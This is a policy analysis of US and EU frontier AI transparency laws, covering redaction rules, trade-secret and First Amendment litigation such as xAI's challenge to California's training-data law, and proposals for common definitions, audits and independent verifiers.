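SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer must describe the character of each redaction, justify it in the published version, and keep the original text for five years. But the developer has to provide the description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a note reading "test results removed for public safety" might be enough.

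No official has to approve a redaction. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 does not expressly grant that power, so the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to see what a company had removed. The RAISE Act permits redactions on much the same terms.

The EU Code requires companies to publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may leave out of these summaries anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

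A redacted document shows readers where something is missing, but a summary doesn't. SB 53 has this weakness too, because it requires only summaries of risk assessments. A company that leaves a failed test out of its summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to describe the omission. A very selective summary might still break the ban on misleading statements.

The experts who advised Newsom after the veto thought that companies could safely publish general details about risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn the people who can fix them. A developer could therefore report that 3 of 20 attacks got past a safeguard without printing the prompts that worked. Many such details stop being sensitive once the developer fixes the flaw, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to restore redacted text when the reason for removing it no longer applies.

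### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used internally. Amendments of 5 September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, removed that requirement. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Assembly committee listed this change among those that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

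Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They also wanted the law to exempt sensitive information altogether, so that developers would not have to justify redactions. The security concern is reasonable, because an office holding summaries from every leading developer is an attractive target.

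However, the change made public comparison harder. The committee itself noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The public can still read about a company's general approach to internal risk, but not what its assessments found. Anyone outside government who wants to compare internal use across companies has to rely on figures that companies volunteer.

### Trade secrets and a list of twelve items

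California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), has tested how much developers must reveal about their methods. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), an extract from the main court ruling on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the twelve items the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

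The law does not define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point". Suppose two developers each train a model on 10 billion web pages of 1,000 words. One could count pages and report 10 billion data points, while the other could count words and report 10 trillion. The law also accepts "general ranges" but does not specify them, so developers could choose ranges that are hard to compare.

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 does not provide for trade-secret redactions. Companies can instead protect their secrets by keeping the summary general, so readers can't see that anything was withheld. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, says that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures without going to court. It also notes that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own, which makes it harder for officials to demand more from a company whose summary is thin.

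xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". On that view, forcing a company to describe them destroys its property. xAI also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated its freedom of speech.

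In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that could show how disclosing a particular item would expose a particular secret might have a stronger case.

Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not very clear on its own, but thought the list after it probably made the requirement clear enough. He also noticed that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. A detailed list can therefore help a law survive a vagueness challenge, as well as make reports easier to compare. SB 53 has less of this protection because it requires "summaries" of risk assessments under only four broad headings.

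### How US courts judge compelled disclosure

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use when a law compels a company to speak:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for speech that is not commercial. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
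- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a case about advertising by lawyers. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

The result often depends on which test a court chooses, and that choice has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since used that ruling to challenge disclosure requirements on very different subjects.

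The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, has decided several such cases.

| What companies had to disclose | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How social media platforms moderate hate speech, misinformation and other categories set by the state | Blocked | Made companies address politically fraught topics |
| Risks that online services pose to children | Blocked | Made companies give opinions on harmful content |
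| Cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate | Blocked | Scientists disputed the risk |
| Notices that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | Allowed | Factual; did not force sellers into a heated political controversy |
| Greenhouse gases from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Allowed for now | Factual and useful to investors |
| Greenhouse gases from suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | Concerned other people's conduct |
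| Financial risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional | Required subjective predictions and judgements |

In the xAI case, Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because its disclosures give the public information for choosing between models. A customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but applied the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

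Under that test, Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that general summaries are of little use to consumers. Comparability therefore matters to a law's legal defence, because if developers' summaries are too vague to compare, the state will find it harder to prove that they help people choose.

xAI appealed, and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. Its brief, summarised in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate product information reach the public.

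A broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as well as AB 2013, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The direct effect would be greatest in California, because Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. A broad victory looks unlikely. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosures on drug prices and climate change, as Dorothy Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not decided the appeal as of early December.

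### Facts and opinions about risk

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the best recent guide to what a state can require. The Ninth Circuit issued it two to one on 9 November 2026. The court decided only which claims were likely to succeed, so the trial court could still reach a different result.

The majority allowed California to make companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), companies had to report facts about their operations but did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The judges also credited studies finding that this kind of mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

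Climate-risk reports fared worse. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court considered these predictions and judgments value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, given within a framework set by the state.

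Some AI disclosures resemble the emissions figures. A developer can report which version of a model it tested, how many attempts the model had, and whether the safeguards were on, without giving an opinion about the future of AI. A statement of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe is closer to a climate-risk report. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, and to connect those facts to a product where possible.

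A disclosure rule can still face legal objections if it requires only numbers. The court objected to requiring companies to report their suppliers' emissions because those figures concerned other people's conduct and companies would often have to estimate them. A rule that made developers estimate how often customers misuse their models might face the same objection. A count of the accounts a developer had closed for misuse would be easier to defend, because it records the developer's own actions.

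California argued that companies can disclose a risk without endorsing any policy, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. The court rejected this argument for climate reports, but it may be stronger for AI. A developer reports on its own product and often its own tests, and SB 53 lets it set its own thresholds. In the social media case, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, which is much of what a frontier AI framework does. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk itself and requires a developer to write a framework even if it doesn't want one.

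Courts may also block requirements to disclose facts. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions figures too. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports Bennett's view that such figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If a higher court agreed, a list of facts about AI tests would need a closer connection to the sale of a product to count as commercial speech.

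A law that required developers to publish only facts would also exclude their judgements. A reader may learn more from a developer's candid view that a safeguard is weak than from a page of scores. Under current law, the safest design would probably specify which facts companies must publish and require each company to publish any risk assessment it has made, in its own terms.

### Fuller reports for officials

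The usual answer to worries about secrecy is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary while regulators, and perhaps auditors, get the details. The EU Code works this way. SB 53 does so only in part. Its confidential reports cover internal use and incidents, but the state doesn't automatically receive a fuller copy of a company's framework or transparency report, so California's officials may see the same redactions as the public.

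Tiered disclosure protects trade secrets fairly well, because regulators don't compete with the companies they oversee. It helps less with security, since every extra copy can leak. A company might show its most sensitive records to officials on its own premises instead of sending them.

Confidentiality doesn't remove the free-speech problem, however. The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement for reports on risks to children, even though the reports were confidential and companies would have given them to the attorney general on request. The court objected to making companies form and express opinions at all. Tiers may still help a law pass the intermediate test, because a state that publishes only what the public can use is less likely to go further than necessary.

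Full reports are not necessarily comparable, either. If five developers define a successful attack in five ways, an official with all five unredacted reports still can't rank the developers. But the official, unlike the public, can ask each company to recalculate its figure using a common definition. A regulator could then publish the result without the underlying details, for example by naming the developers whose safeguards stopped at least 95% of attacks in a common test. If regulators don't publish such findings, the public has to trust that someone made the comparison.

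### When each company withholds something different

Suppose five developers must answer the same ten questions, and each may withhold three answers. If each chose its three at random, the chance that all five would answer a given question would be 0.7^5, or about 17%, so on average readers could compare all five developers on fewer than two questions. If a rule made every developer withhold the same three answers, readers could compare them on seven. Even a rule that withheld the same five answers would leave five questions to compare, about three times as many as random redactions would.

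Companies choose what to redact. They may all withhold the same details about protecting model weights, which would leave readers more to compare than random redactions would. But a company also has an incentive to cite security when removing its worst result, and a reader who counted reported failures would then favour the company that had removed the most. The Assembly committee warned that differences in the detail of model cards can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

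A law could reduce this problem by specifying which answers companies may withhold and which they must always publish. Test dates, model versions, the number of attempts and whether outsiders took part would give an attacker little help, so companies should rarely need to redact them. Companies could publish more sensitive figures as ranges set by the regulator. Detailed results of biological tests and descriptions of unfixed flaws would mostly stay confidential. The public could then compare developers' testing methods much more fully than their test results.

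## Who could set and check common definitions?

If a law fixes which answers companies may withhold and which ranges they must use for the rest, somebody has to write and update the list. The same body could define terms that developers now define for themselves, such as "substantially modified". Several public bodies already have part of this power. Different federal plans from 2026 would give it to officials, private verifiers or the companies.

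### The bodies that exist now

California has given its Department of Technology a precise task and little power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in its call for comments, tells it to consider:

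- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, adopting a federal definition where it fits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will cover it
- how complicated the test is to apply
- whether people other than the developer can verify the result

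It is hard to find one test that gives companies advance notice and lets outsiders verify the result. A developer can plan how much computing it will use, but outsiders can't see how much it used. Anyone can look up a listed company's revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A test of a model's capabilities would track danger more closely, but the company would learn the result only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test does fairly well, because companies budget ahead and financial auditors already check what they spend.

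The choice of threshold will soon matter more. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The department might recommend a higher threshold to keep the law focused on the frontier. But its review covers only who must report, and it has no duty to propose definitions of "extensively" or "deploy".

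New York's new office can go further from January 2027, because it may write rules and add reporting requirements. It could probably require each company to state how it measures "extensive" use, or issue a form for risk summaries. The state's registration requirement will give it a list of companies to send the form to. The office may do none of this, and its rules would bind companies only under New York law. Readers elsewhere might still benefit, since a developer may prefer to write one document for all three state laws. Mondaq notes that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match all three.

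In Europe, the AI Office receives full reports from the companies that signed the Code, so it can see where their definitions differ and issue guidance. The AI Act also provides for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, so companies would have a strong reason to use any definition it contained. But standards committees can be slow, and they rely heavily on experts from industry. Because the full reports are confidential, common European definitions would help officials long before they helped the public.

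California may soon have a stronger body than its Department of Technology. In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), a state agency must publish its criteria for the verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

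The governor's September order asked experts to consider standards that a verification organisation "deemed adequate", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Under the resulting report, published on 16 November, California would instead set mandatory standards itself. Licensed verifiers would turn these into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), says bluntly that the state, not companies, should set the baseline. This would reverse SB 53's approach, but it requires new legislation, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

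### Audits against a company's own rules

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether a developer followed the framework it wrote for itself. Financial auditors, by contrast, check every company's accounts against shared accounting standards.

Suppose developer A promises extra safeguards once a model doubles a novice's success rate in a laboratory task, and developer B promises them once a model multiplies the rate by five. Each then builds a model that raises the rate from 10% to 30%. A adds the safeguards it promised, B doesn't have to add any, and each developer's auditor can truthfully report full compliance.

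The audits could still reveal how companies interpret their own terms. To check whether a developer reviewed a model's risks before using it "extensively", an auditor has to determine what that word means at that company. If lawmakers required the published report to list every such interpretation, readers could compare them, and the state would not have to prescribe a definition.

Audits also differ in thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's findings. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and assess the whole company as well as its models.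 Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

The levels would standardise how auditors describe the strength of their evidence, but not what a company has to do to pass. For example, a level 1 audit might find no problems at one developer while a level 2 audit finds two at another, perhaps only because the second auditor saw more. Printing the levels on both reports would warn readers of that possibility. But if developers A and B each received a clean report at level 2, their thresholds would still differ as much as before.

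Brundage and colleagues would go beyond the Illinois audit in other ways. They want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. Every report would have the same structure and state the conditions under which its findings hold. The findings would lapse when a model changes too much, which suits models that change constantly. But two companies with different auditors may be no easier to compare if the auditors choose their own measures.

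The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in more auditing.

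### What the federal plans would define

Three of the plans below are proposals for legislation, and the White House accord is a voluntary agreement.

| | What it would settle for everyone | What it would leave open | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Minimum standards for frameworks in five risk areas; "deployment", which includes internal use | Companies' own methods and thresholds above the minimum | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private ones |
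| FRONTIER Act | Minimum framework requirements; criteria for a "substantial modification"; report formats, if officials choose | Companies' thresholds, within those requirements; verifiers' test methods, subject to approval | Yearly compliance auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A duty to undergo outside evaluation | What counts as safe; standards for evaluators | Evaluators that certify themselves |
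| White House accord | Four layers of internal and external control | Standards and definitions, which the companies would develop | An outside auditor or evaluator |

Of these, the blueprint from the advocacy group ARI gives the government the largest role. A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed cycle, using companies' published commitments, government analysis and independent research. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum for all developers. Companies would have to express their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and explain why their tests were sufficient.

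ARI separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit ties both to each company's promises. Private examiners might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. The standards could also never fall below the safety margin of the previous cycle, which would stop companies from weakening their commitments together, as several did with their promises to pause. But to enforce this rule, the regulator would have to determine whether a new technical standard gave a smaller margin than the old one, and nobody can yet measure that for most catastrophic risks.

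The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, is closer to the state laws and keeps their definition of "deploy." It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and to write criteria for deciding when a company has substantially modified a model. Those criteria would address the problem of companies defining their own trigger terms more directly than anything in the other plans.

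The bill's definition of "substantial modification" may limit those criteria. It covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Daily changes to a model inside the company may not qualify, because "deploy" means giving third parties access. The bill is clearer than the state laws about internal use. A framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, without the state laws' qualifier "extensively."

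Most duties would apply only to developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The hypothetical developer described earlier, which spends $2 billion a year and earns almost nothing, would still be exempt from most of them. ARI's test would cover that developer because it requires only the 10^26 computing threshold and $100 million in yearly training costs.

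The bill would let the Under Secretary raise these thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, perhaps because developers had trained them on larger models' outputs, only Congress could extend the law to them. ARI's regulator could adjust the computing threshold as it became a worse guide to capability, and might eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

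The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, likes that verifiers would compete under one public standard.

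But the public standard is hard to apply consistently. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits were worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The benefits would outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.5% ($50 billion ÷ $10 trillion). A verifier that estimated a 0.1% chance would find the safeguards adequate, and one that estimated 1% would not. With no record of past catastrophes, it would be very difficult to show which was right.

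The bill may also do too little to set up the office that would carry it out, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some in industry objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September the bill was still before a House committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*).

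Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave much more to the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest criticism of it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in the article, expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The draft would also displace state laws like SB 53, so only Congress could add a common definition later. Hashim does praise its provisions on security and automated AI research. Anthropic has said it will revise the language on state laws.

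The White House accord is the closest thing to an industry standards body. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They also promised to have outsiders assess whether their controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so these assessments have the same limit as the Illinois audits, and they lack the force of law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply.

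The companies know their own testing practices best, and they could probably agree sooner than a legislature on how to report the number of a model's attempts at a question. But they have less reason to agree on a measure that would make one of them look bad.

The federal government may already have common criteria that the public can't see. It finished a voluntary framework for testing new models by early August, but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results.

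### When a definition is ready

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the states' decision to begin with transparency on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A bad standard could last for years, especially if companies had built their testing around it. But this is a stronger argument against prescribing a test or a safeguard than against defining the terms companies use in their reports.

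*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, calls the same difficulty an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. According to the report, early choices about how detailed frameworks should be will probably shape California's management of AI risk for years.

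By that reasoning, a framework should be detailed enough for officials to check the company's claims and learn from the result. It should describe both the test and the test result that would make the company act. Two companies could meet these requirements with different tests.

Some terms are not ready for a fixed definition. California's November report recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether that would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but these questions need answers before anyone can enforce a limit. The California report also proposes that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development,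 according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and that disclosure depends on the same answers.

A reasonable test of a common definition is whether two honest engineers would give the same answer from the same records. They would agree on a model's version or the date it was tested, and probably on the number of attempts once someone had defined an attempt, but not on how much the model helps a novice build a weapon.

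### Between free choice and a single template

A regulator could require a core set of items and let companies write the rest as free narrative. The core might contain the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, and who ran each test. In the narrative, a company could explain that a low score meant little because its model had refused half the questions. The core items would need definitions, since Europe's social media platforms reported different things under identical headings. Readers might also look only at the core, and companies would then put their effort there and fill the narrative with boilerplate.

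Another design would let each company keep its own definition but require it to report under a standard one too. American securities rules do this for profit. A listed company may publish an "adjusted" figure, but it must also show the nearest standard figure and explain the difference. In AI, the standard definition of a substantial modification might be any change that raises a dangerous-capability score by a tenth since the last report.

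| Invented figures for one year | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modifications, by the company's own definition | 2 | 6 |
| Substantial modifications, by the standard definition | 9 | 6 |

D changes its models three times as often as C by the companies' own definitions, but by the standard definition C changes its models more often and publishes a report on fewer than a quarter of the changes. Readers need both rows to see this. Reporting both figures also makes a premature standard less harmful, because a company that finds the standard misleading can explain why and show its own figure. The main drawback is that companies have to count everything twice.

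A lighter option is "comply or explain", under which a company either uses the standard definition or gives its reasons for departing from it. Britain's corporate governance code has long worked this way, and regulators there have repeatedly complained about thin explanations. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an official could read every explanation and send back the poor ones. The EU Code resembles this, since a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the Act.

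Comply or explain probably suits test methods best, because a developer may have good technical reasons to use a different test. It suits trigger terms less well, because a company's stated reading of "extensively" doesn't show what it would have reported under a broader reading. The same is true of a bank's stated definition of AI. For those terms, publishing both definitions would be more useful.

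### Keeping the definitions independent

All these designs depend on the independence of whoever writes and checks the standard. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want the companies to keep working with them. The state's November report therefore suggests that officials might assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. ARI would pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an examiner's income that could come from one developer, and rotate examiners. The U.S. House bill would forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the findings.

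Paying auditors differently would not protect the independence of the people who write the definitions. Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, and they move between companies, governments and research groups. Among those who worked on or advised on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives the internal-use summaries. This doesn't show that their advice was biased, and banning such moves would leave regulators with less expertise.

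It would help if outsiders could see who asked for which definition. The California Department of Technology told commenters on its review that it might publish every response with the sender's name. If it does, readers can check which models each developer's preferred threshold would leave out.
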